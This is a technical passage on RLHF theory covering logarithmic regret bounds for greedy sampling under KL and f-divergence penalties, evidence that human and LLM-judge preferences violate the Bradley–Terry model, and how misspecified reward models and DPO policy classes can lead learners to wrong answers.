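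Suppose that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward function belongs to a finite class 𝓡 with eluder dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most of order

$$\frac1\beta\, e^{2/\beta}\; d\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|\,T}{\delta}.$$

The main text gives the factor as e^(1/β), but the proof in the appendix yields the larger one shown here. This larger factor contains e^(2/β) because the policy π′ in the quadratic bound is not the policy that generated the answers, and the two policies' probabilities for an answer can differ by a factor of up to e^(2/β). For linear rewards, d itself grows like log T, so the bound is of order (log T)². As with XPO, the regret counts only the current policy's answers, not the reference answers in the duels.

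The factor e^(2/β)/β is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 7 × 10⁸⁸ at β = 0.01.

Even at β = 1, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Wu and colleagues give the constant in front of the bound as 4e, but it should be 8e², or about 59, because the proof squares the errors but not the slope that converts them from win probability to reward. A learner that always used the reference policy would have a regret of at most 1/8 per round, because the penalty leaves little to gain. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, an eluder dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the bound improves on this only after about 820,000 duels.

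A second theorem shows that, under a strong penalty, the learner need not adapt its sampling at all. If the reference policy wrote both answers in every stored duel, a single fit gives a policy within ε of the optimum after a number of duels of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}.$$

Halving ε doubles this number, whereas under a √T regret bound it would quadruple.

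Wu and colleagues also simulated a problem with six answers and linear rewards at β = 1. Over five runs, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than two versions with an exploration bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

### What regularized regret measures

Logarithmic regret here means that the learner quickly approaches the best policy near the reference policy, which may be far from a policy that always gives the best answer. In the earlier example with two answers of rewards 1 and 1/2, the reference policy writes the better one 1% of the time, and at β = 1 the optimal policy writes it 1.6% of the time. A learner that has found this optimal policy has no further regularized regret, but its average reward is still 0.49 below that of always writing the better answer, so its regret in reward alone grows in proportion to T.

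A smaller β brings the two kinds of regret closer together. If the reference policy generates the best answer with probability p, the optimal policy's average reward is at most β ln(1/p) below that answer's reward. With p = 1%, lowering this bound to 0.1 requires a β of about 0.022, which makes the factor in the greedy regret bound larger than 10⁴¹.

### Agreement with the failure of passive exploration

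Xie and colleagues showed that online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds. This result concerns what happens as β shrinks, while the logarithmic bound holds β fixed and lets T grow. Both contain an exponential in 1/β:

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor e^(2/β)/β in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | example does not apply | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | fewer than two | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
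| 0.02 | 259 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 7.2 × 10⁸⁸ |

At β = 0.01, the logarithmic bound is uninformative for the 134,000 rounds in which passive exploration can fail and for any realistic number of rounds after that.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The failure example suggests that some exponential factor is, because the example also applies to greedy sampling. If the two candidate reward functions are the true one and one that gives both answers the same reward, they fit the duels equally well until the rare answer appears. Until then, the learner keeps the reference policy if it breaks ties in favor of the equal-reward function.

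A small change to the example gives a larger exponent. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference policy generates the better answer with probability e^(−0.9/β). For small β, the reference policy is about 0.1 below the optimum, and the learner can be stuck with it for about e^(0.9/β)/2 rounds. Replacing 0.9 with a number closer to 1 lengthens this period and reduces the loss per round. The exponent in the best possible bound for greedy sampling with this tie-breaking rule is therefore between about 1/β and 2/β.

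### β depends on the scale of the reward

The optimal policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so the effect of β depends on its size relative to the reward range R. For a general range, the exponential in the greedy bound becomes e^(2R/β). Wu and colleagues assume that R is at most 1, which implies that the worst answer beats the best one in at least about 27% of duels.

In the earlier example of questions with a single correct solution, R is at least 9.2, so the exponential is about 10⁸ at β = 1 and 10⁸⁰ at β = 0.1. Converting win probability to reward adds another factor of κ², also about 10⁸. The theorem's constant absorbs this factor only when R ≤ 1. So we can't tell from the XPO experiments' use of β = 0.1 alone whether plain sampling would have explored enough.

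The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' simulation. If they generated the rewards as described, the rewards average about 3 rather than lying between 0 and 1, so β = 1 was a weaker penalty there than in the theorem.

### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show that a regret bound for greedy sampling doesn't need the eluder dimension, because the penalty makes each new duel resemble the earlier ones. They analyse the same algorithm and prove that its regret under the Bradley–Terry model is of order

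$$\frac1\beta\, e^{2/\beta}\; \log T\; \log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|\,T}{\delta}.$$

The argument is simplest when the learner observes scores. In round t, the fitted reward function's expected squared error, summed over the previous t − 1 rounds, is at most of order log(|𝓡|T/δ), so the average per round is at most of order log(|𝓡|T/δ)/(t − 1). Every past policy gives each answer a probability within a factor of e^(2/β) of its probability under π′, so the expected squared error under π′ is at most e^(2/β) times this average. The loss in round t is therefore of order 1/t, and the losses sum to order log T.

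The earlier example of one option with reward 1 among 999 with reward 0 shows why the eluder dimension can matter so little, even when it is close to 1,000. Suppose the reference policy chooses every option equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the good option only 0.27% of the time, so a learner that never found it would have a regret of 0.0007 per round. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses it 96% of the time, and the regret from never finding it is 0.31 per round.

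The bound still contains the factor e^(2/β)/β and the logarithm of the class size, which is very large for a neural network. The theorem also still assumes realizability and rewards between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues also analyse a version with an exploration bonus. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d}{\beta},\; \sqrt{dT}\right\},$$

which contains the eluder dimension but no exponential in 1/β. Comparing the two bounds, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2/β) log T is smaller than d. After a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension above about 100 at β = 1, but above about seven billion at β = 0.1.

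In a simulation with scores instead of duels, greedy sampling had lower regret when β was large or moderate, and the bonus helped when β was small. The problem had three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, which is too small to test the effect of a large eluder dimension.

### Penalties other than KL

Some training methods replace the KL penalty to discourage a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study penalties of the form

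$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right)\right],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(z) = z log z. For the penalties they cover, the slope of f becomes infinitely steep as z approaches zero, so the optimal policy never rules out an answer. This excludes the plain chi-squared penalty, (z − 1)², under which the optimal policy can give a poor answer zero probability. The sum of the KL and chi-squared penalties qualifies.

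The loss is again quadratic in the estimation error, but multiplied by a factor C, the largest value of 1/(z f″(z)) over the policies the learner considers. C is 1 for KL and below 1 for KL plus chi-squared. For forward KL, where f(z) = −log z, C is the largest factor by which a policy can raise an answer's probability.

Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for these penalties, but their algorithm uses an exploration bonus. A second algorithm has no bonus and favours answers whose probabilities would change most if the rewards were slightly wrong. Its shortfall after T rounds is of order 1/T once T is large enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for T. Greedy sampling did well as a baseline in simulations with ten answers, but they prove no regret bound for it.

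For forward KL, a bound that depends on the penalty only through β may be impossible for greedy sampling. Suppose two answers have rewards 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the reference policy writes the better answer once in a million times. Under the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy writes it 2.2% of the time. Forward KL penalizes making an answer rarer but hardly penalizes making a rare answer common, so the optimal policy writes the better answer about 90% of the time, and C is about 900,000. The optimal policy would still write it about 90% of the time if it were even rarer under the reference policy. A greedy learner that starts from the reference policy could therefore go arbitrarily long without sampling it, even with β fixed.

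## Whether human comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all the guarantees above assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its formula combines five claims, which can fail separately:

- Each option has one fixed reward.
- The win probability depends only on the gap between two rewards.
- The logistic function turns the gap into a probability.
- Each answer is independent of the others.
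- All judges share the same rewards.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list of claims and adds that real preferences often violate them. But it can be hard to tell which claim has failed. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the cause may be a judge with circular preferences, a judge who changed her mind between questions, several judges with different tastes, or chance.

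Chance alone produces many cycles. If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and each pair duels once, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 13% chance of a cycle. With equal rewards, the chance is 25%. Because odds multiply across pairs, the model predicts that cycles in the two directions are equally likely, whatever the rewards. Cycles that mostly run in one direction are therefore much better evidence against the model than a high number of cycles.

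### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles in one direction comes from Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which offered students five gambles ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from a to e raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. The students saw the chances only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to prefer the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

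Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this pattern in a first session. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. The majority choices of six students contained cycles, all in the predicted direction, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five of them under Tversky's test.

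The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply to about 385 to 1, which means he should have chosen a over e 99.7% of the time. He did so only 15% of the time. Another student explained that he chose the gamble with the higher prize if the chances of winning were close, and otherwise the one with the better chance. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

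Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles can be produced at all, so his screened sample provides little evidence of how common they are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to induce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice.

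### Transitive preferences that vary

Majority choices can form a cycle even if each choice follows a consistent ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. Over a term, her choices form the same cycle as in the rock-paper-scissors example, with each place beating the next in two thirds of her choices between them.

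Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker hypothesis, that at each moment a person has some complete ranking, which may change from one question to the next. For up to five options, this is equivalent to requiring, for every three options x, y and z, that

$$p(x,y) + p(y,z) - p(x,z) \le 1.$$

The adviser satisfies this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone would violate it by choosing x over y and y over z 90% of the time each, but x over z only 70% of the time.

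In Tversky's data, the choices of six of the eight students fell outside these limits, but only one student's did so by a clearly significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, two violated the limits significantly, and both came from the same person. The number of cycles was a poor guide to which data sets failed the test, since twelve that passed contained more cycles than one of the two that failed.

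Researchers still dispute whether people's preferences really form cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, using models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. A model that predicts cycles fitted well, and better than the other models, for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. Using earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications, they also calculate that there is strong evidence against the view that choices come from varying rankings for about a quarter of participants.

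The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has one fixed reward. Varying rankings contradict this assumption just as cyclic preferences do, so it matters little for the model who is right. Tversky's first student comfortably passes the test of Regenwetter and colleagues (p = 0.34), and varying rankings would make him rational, but no fixed set of rewards comes close to fitting his choices. The adviser's choices also contradict the assumption, unless the learner knows which day it is and can treat the day as part of the context.

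### Similar options and the order of presentation

The second claim, that only the reward gap matters, is doubtful when options share features. Suppose a judge is indifferent between two long answers, P and Q, which take different approaches. Correcting one typo in P gives P′, which beats P 95% of the time. Since P and Q have equal rewards, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that P′ also beats Q 95% of the time. But a corrected typo would hardly affect the choice between two different approaches, so the real figure is probably close to 50%. People can compare similar options more reliably than dissimilar ones with the same reward gap, and the model has no term for similarity.

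The Bradley–Terry model also has no term for the order of presentation. Suppose the option shown first gets an advantage equal to one unit of reward. An option that is better by one unit then wins 88% of its duels when shown first and 50% when shown second. If the learner randomizes the order, the option wins 69% of the time instead of the 73% the model predicts. Under randomization, win probabilities are therefore closer to 50% than the model predicts, but the better option still wins more often.

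Wording can change choices more radically. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of behavioural research in which people chose differently when a "90% survival rate" was described as a "10% mortality rate", or preferred A in a direct choice but gave B the higher score. If people can choose one option but score the other higher, a single fixed reward can't explain both responses. Ghafouri and colleagues think many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They expect more problems with judgements about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, because annotators may make up a preference on the spot.

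### The shape of the noise

Different link functions give similar predictions for small reward gaps and very different ones for large gaps. The table shows how often the weaker option wins under the logistic link, a normal link scaled to match it, and a logistic link with a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed.

| Reward gap | Logistic | Normal | Logistic with 10% random answers |
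|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% | 5.2% |

A few hundred duels at a gap of 1 would not be enough to distinguish the three links, so the choice of link seldom affects the fit. At a gap of 6, however, their predictions differ by a factor of up to 250. Theorems whose constants depend on the link's slope at large gaps therefore rely on the part of the curve for which ordinary preference data provide the least evidence.

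### Judges who disagree

Even if every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled answers may not. Suppose that for half the judges, A is 3 units of reward better than B, and B is 3 better than C. For the other half, both gaps are −1. A then beats B in a pooled duel with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(3) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.61,$$

and B beats C with the same probability. The Bradley–Terry model would predict from these figures that A beats C 71% of the time. The true figure is the average of σ(6) and σ(−2), which is only 56%. The judges in the first half are already nearly certain that A beats B, so doubling the gap barely changes their answers, while the second half moves further towards C.

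The fitted rewards depend on which pairs the learner compares. The estimated gap between A and C is 0.90 if the learner compares only neighbours, 0.23 if it compares A with C directly, and 0.46 if it compares all three pairs equally often. The average of the judges' own gaps is 2. When all three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted model also predicts that A beats B 56% of the time and C 61%, but the true figures are 61% and 56%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooling doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on how the comparisons were sampled and fitted.

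Three groups of judges can produce a cycle, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, even if every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. If each group in that example gives its first, second and third choices rewards of 6, 3 and 0, each option beats the next 64% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these duels gives all three options the same reward, although no judge is indifferent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar cycle and says the Bradley–Terry assumption wastes data, because it would hold only if the learner used one person's answers and discarded the rest.

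Disagreement also makes answers from the same judge dependent. In the example with two halves, suppose ten randomly chosen judges each compare A with B 100 times. If the 1,000 answers were independent draws from the population, the standard error of A's observed share of wins would be 1.5 percentage points. It is actually about 11 points, because the share depends mainly on how many of the ten judges belong to each half. A confidence set that treats the answers as independent would be far too small.

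More data of the same kind may not reveal the groups. If half the judges rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the judges in the second. If each judge answers only one duel, the learner can't tell these populations apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't, in general, identify the mix of annotator types, and that learners need rankings of at least three answers.

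### How often annotators agree

When people compare answers from language models, they agree about four times out of five. *TaP* (2025) reports that agreement between human annotators approached 80% on 300 randomly chosen samples. In tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotations matched reference labels 81% of the time for objective preferences and 76% for subjective ones. The annotators for *Omni-Reward* (2025) were PhD students who judged answers by detailed written criteria, but the project still removed 15% of the samples because they couldn't reach a consensus.

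This much disagreement is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If two judges share rewards and each independently picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 80% when p is 0.89, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.1. But two judges would also agree about 80% of the time if 89% of people always preferred one answer and 11% always preferred the other. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask the same person the same question again. She would contradict herself about 20% of the time if her choices were random as the model assumes, and never if her preference were fixed.

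*Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarizes research that attributes much of the disagreement among annotators to ambiguous questions and differing values rather than to mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual annotators' inconsistencies in two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

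These results show that it matters whose answers enter the data. They don't show that the removed annotators had no real preferences, since inconsistent annotators may also differ from the others in their values. The results concern ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about duels.

### Model judges

In most of the language-model experiments described above, the judge was another model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older models compare answers from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% to 8% of the prompts, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair.

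Other judges' rates fall in between. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama-3-8B. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different data. The Bradley–Terry model can produce rates this high by chance when rewards are close, so these rates alone aren't enough to reject it.

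A stricter test is whether the violations are larger than noise could produce. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They measured how far the win probabilities departed from strong stochastic transitivity, which holds whenever a single set of rewards and an increasing link function produce the answers. The departures were larger than noise could explain for nearly all combinations of model and task, and remained significant when they fixed the prompt wording and presentation order.

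In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The two factual tasks also produced violations of transitivity, although both have a correct order. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing link therefore wouldn't make the model fit these judges.

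Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rewards and its own rate of random answers. The mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. When fitted to human answers to the car dilemmas, it used the equivalent of about 2.6 sets of rewards, as we might expect when the answers come from many people.

However, the mixture doesn't explain all the violations. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit used only one set of rewards on three of the four tasks, although the test had found violations there too. For some other models, the fit used almost five sets, but in simulations the method recovered the true sets well only up to four. The seven models are also fairly small, so the strongest current judges may behave differently.

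### The case for the model

Few users of the Bradley–Terry model believe it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says it often works well in practice, and Skywork-Reward-V2 uses it while acknowledging that human preferences are often intransitive.

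It is hard to do much better than the Bradley–Terry model on ordinary preference data. If two annotators agree 80% of the time, even a perfect model of the win probabilities would predict a new annotator's choice only 80% to 89% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across pairs. If a data set has only one pair of answers for each prompt, it can't contain a cycle, so some reward function can fit every preference in it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) correctly argues that scalar rewards can't represent the cyclic patterns in feedback from diverse people, but held-out accuracy on data with one pair per prompt can't show how common those patterns are. A fair comparison with more general models needs three or more answers to each prompt, with every pair of them compared.

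The model can also rank options correctly when its probabilities are wrong. If every pair duels equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by total wins. When the true probabilities come from a single set of rewards through any increasing link function, a better option wins more often on average. With enough duels, the ranking is therefore correct even if the link function isn't logistic.

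This argument fails if the learner compares some pairs and not others. Suppose options W, X, Y and Z have rewards 9, 5, 4 and 0, and the judge answers at random 10% of the time. The learner compares only W with X, W with Z, and Y with Z. W beats X 93% of the time and Z 95% of the time, and Y beats Z 93% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit places X 2.6 units below W but Y only 0.3 below, so it wrongly ranks Y above X. Online learners choose their pairs and rarely compare all pairs equally often.

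Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that the ranking survives in practice. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, averaged over all prompts, contained no cycles when each pair appeared in both orders. The fitted ranking agreed with a public ranking based on human votes on about 93% of pairs of models, compared with 91% for a ranking made by comparing every model with the same opponent. The improvement is about four pairs out of 190, and part of it may come from the larger number of comparisons. RLHF also has to compare single answers, which are harder to rank than averages over many prompts.

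### When judges are wrong

A judge's comparisons can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still be a poor guide to which answers are better, as with the judges who prefer fluent answers to correct ones. If a judge prefers answers that agree with her own opinions, apart from logistic noise, the reward is the amount of agreement, and a learner with low regret will favor answers that agree with her.

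Judges may also miss a flaw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, or prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful. Suppose 30% of judges recognize that a confident answer is wrong and choose the correct one 95% of the time, while the other 70% choose the correct one only 20% of the time. The correct answer then wins 42.5% of duels, and the learner estimates a reward 0.30 higher for the wrong one. More duels would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

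Repeating questions doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who misses a flaw once will probably miss it again. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about instructions. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer very consistently, even if the researchers meant something else. Finding such errors requires checking the answers by other means, such as running the code or asking an expert.

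## What the guarantees say when the model is wrong

Most of the regret proofs begin by showing that the confidence set contains the true reward function. This step fails if the judges don't follow the Bradley–Terry model or if the learner's class of reward functions leaves out the true one, and the learner can then settle permanently on a bad option.

### Where the proof breaks

If the true reward function is a candidate and the link function is correct, no other candidate can predict the answers better on average, so the true function stays in the confidence set. Zhang and colleagues and most other theorists assume realizability for this reason.

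If no candidate gives the true win probabilities, the fit approaches the candidate that comes closest on the pairs the learner has compared. With n(a, b) duels between options a and b, and a large number of duels overall, the fitted reward function is

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{a,b} n(a,b)\; d_{\rm KL}\Big(p(a,b)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big),$$

where 𝓡 is the class of candidates and d_KL is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this for DPO, and the same calculation applies to any maximum-likelihood fit. The counts n(a, b) make no difference when some candidate fits every pair exactly. Otherwise they decide which errors the fit tolerates.

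Every further duel adds to the loss of the candidates that fit these pairs worse. The confidence set therefore shrinks around the best-fitting wrong function about as fast as it would around the true one, and it can exclude candidates that rank the options correctly.

Optimism protects the learner only if the confidence set contains the true reward function, and a wrong model can exclude that function. If the set excludes every function that favours the best option, the learner may never try that option again. The confidence widths still shrink as they would under a correct model, so the learner stops exploring.

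### The same matrix, different pairs

In the A/B/C matrix, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Suppose A and B are each compared only with C. The fitted score of A is then log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, above that of C, and the fitted score of B is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, above that of C. This puts B above A by 2.54 and implies that B would beat A 93% of the time, although B actually wins only 40% of their duels.

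With the illustrative threshold of 2 used earlier, about 21 duels are enough to remove every reward function that rates A at least as highly as B. The learner then plays B against itself. Because that duel gives no information, the learner never corrects its mistake, and every round adds 0.10 to preference regret against A, for a total of 100,000 after a million rounds.

Other choices of pairs lead to other answers:

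| Duels the learner has seen | Fitted lead of A over B | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only against C | −2.54 | 7% |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.22 | 44% |
| 90% A against B, 5% each against C | 0.36 | 59% |
| A only against B | 0.41 | 60% |

A ranks first once more than 47% of all duels are between A and B, if the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. An adaptive learner may reach this share without any special precaution, because if it drops C early, it will mostly compare A with B and rank A first. But if it starts with 1,000 duels of A against C and 1,000 of B against C, it would need 1,750 duels between A and B to rank A first, and it won't run them if it is already confident that B is best.

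RUCB avoids this mistake because it estimates every pair separately, so it uses only duels between A and B to determine whether one beats the other. A Bradley–Terry learner can infer that result from the duels each has with C, which saves many duels when the model is right.

XPO draws one answer in each duel from the reference policy. If the reference policy almost always produces C, nearly every duel includes C, however often the current policy produces A or B. B's fitted reward is then about 2.5 higher than A's. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for these fitted rewards raises B's probability relative to A's by a factor of about 10¹¹.

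POPO's guarantee concerns win rates against a fixed opponent, and B is the best choice against C. SE-POPO then uses its current policy as the next opponent. A is the best choice against B, so if each stage used only its own duels, SE-POPO would move from B to A and stay there. In the rock-paper-scissors matrix, it would keep moving from each option to the one that beats it.

### A wrong link with the right order

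The mildest error is a wrong link function. A true reward exists, and a better option always has a higher chance of winning, but the logistic function gives the wrong probabilities. The fitted ranking can be wrong if the learner compares only some pairs, as in the earlier example with W, X, Y and Z.

A learner that plays the top option needs only a correct ranking, but under a KL penalty the optimal policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Suppose the judge picks at random 10% of the time and one answer has a reward 6 units higher than another. The better answer wins 94.8% of the duels, so a Bradley–Terry fit estimates a gap of 2.9. If the reference policy writes the better answer 1% of the time and β is 1, the optimal policy writes it 80% of the time, while the policy based on the fitted gap writes it 15% of the time. The fitted policy's KL-regularized objective is 0.98 below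 the optimum in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a policy can be learned without knowing the link function, provided that the policy class contains the optimal policy exactly and some further conditions hold. The paper doesn't analyse the case where the class lacks the optimal policy, but it warns that the objective could then have several maximizers far apart, or favour a reward that fits the preferences well but leads to a worse policy.

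### A reward outside the class

Suppose the link is right but the learner's function class doesn't contain the true reward. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) studies this problem for learners that observe noisy scores. It assumes that some function with norm at most B is within ε of the true reward at every point.

The usual confidence intervals are then too narrow, because part of each score's error is a fixed bias that doesn't average out. Bogunovic and Krause's first algorithm knows ε and adds a term to the confidence multiplier, which becomes

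$$\beta_t + \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{t}}{\sqrt{\lambda}},$$

where λ is the assumed variance of the noise. The widths of the chosen points add up to order √(γ_T·T), where γ_T is the maximum information gain. Multiplying this sum by the extra ε√T gives an additional regret of order

$$\epsilon\, T \sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

For linear rewards in d features, this is εT√d, up to logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and Krause also show that regret of order εT is unavoidable in general. They credit Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz with proving that the factor √d is also necessary when there are many more options than features.

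The factor can be large. With ε = 0.05, a learner given the closest function in the class could play that function's best option and lose at most 0.1 per round. But if the learner has to find this function from scores, the guarantee with 100 features allows a loss of about 0.5 per round. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and two inputs, √γ_T is about 7 after a million rounds, ignoring logarithms. It keeps growing, so the bound on average regret eventually gets worse with more data.

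Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm doesn't need to know ε. It works in phases that double in length, always measures the most uncertain remaining point, and drops points that look clearly worse. Since the intervals may be wrong, it can drop the best point, but a nearly optimal one provably survives each phase. A similar partial guarantee would be desirable for duels.

Kernels such as the squared exponential can approximate any continuous function on a bounded space as closely as desired if the norm limit B is large enough. A larger B reduces the error ε but weakens the rest of the bound. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it also allows a larger reward range and a larger κ.

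A similar calculation works for the linear dueling algorithms. If every reward is within ε of a linear function, every reward gap is within 2ε of a linear one. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so every win probability is within ε/2 of one that the class can produce. Over t duels, this bias increases the necessary confidence radius by at most κε√t/2. After this enlargement the proof goes through again, but regret gains a term of order

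$$\kappa\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{d}\;T.$$

With d = 10 and R = 10, the term exceeds the largest possible regret unless ε is below about 0.00014. A proof that used the slope at each pair's actual gap might reduce the factor κ.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) covers the case where the learner fits a fixed set of n comparisons instead of choosing its own pairs. When the true reward isn't linear, its bounds for two-stage RLHF and DPO each gain a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. For two-stage RLHF, the term is 2ε_app, where ε_app measures how well a linear reward can approximate the true one. For DPO, it is the smaller of 2ε_app and a quantity proportional to β times the KL divergence between the approximating policy and the optimal one.

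### When DPO's policy class is too small

In DPO the policy also defines the reward function, so too small a policy class limits the rewards the learner can express. A language model with d weights can represent at most a d-dimensional set of reward functions, but an arbitrary reward function can assign a separate value to every pair of prompt and answer. Some misspecification is therefore likely, although dimension alone doesn't determine how large it is for the rewards that matter.

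Gopalan and colleagues give an example with unlimited data from a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Three answers have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The policy has a single adjustable weight θ:

$$\pi_\theta \;\propto\; \big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The implied rewards of the three answers are βθ, −βθ and 0, so the first two can't both have a higher implied reward than the third, although both are better than it.

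If the data contain only duels between the first and third answers, DPO matches their true gap of 1 by setting βθ = 1. The implied rewards for the three answers are then 1, −1 and 0, so the second answer, which is the best, ranks last. With β = 1, the policy produces the second-best answer 67% of the time and the best one 9% of the time. Its average reward is 1.85, lower than the reference policy's 2.

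If the data contain only duels between the first two answers, DPO sets βθ = −1/2 and the average reward rises to 2.20. DPO moves in the wrong direction when more than about 65% of the duels are between the first and third answers and the rest are divided equally between the other two pairs.

This failure can occur even under the strong condition that the reference policy covers every policy in the class. That condition holds here because no policy can make an answer more than three times as likely as the reference policy does. The failure also occurs with an exact optimizer, since the wrong policy minimizes the loss. Two-stage RLHF could avoid it if the separate reward model learned the three rewards correctly. The second stage would then choose θ by the policy's average reward and KL penalty, so the average reward couldn't fall below the reference policy's.

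Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable number to each answer's implied reward. They restrict these numbers to combinations that, to a first approximation, would not change the policy in the second stage of RLHF. The numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They prove that, for large β, AuxDPO comes close to the policy that RLHF would find with the correct reward.

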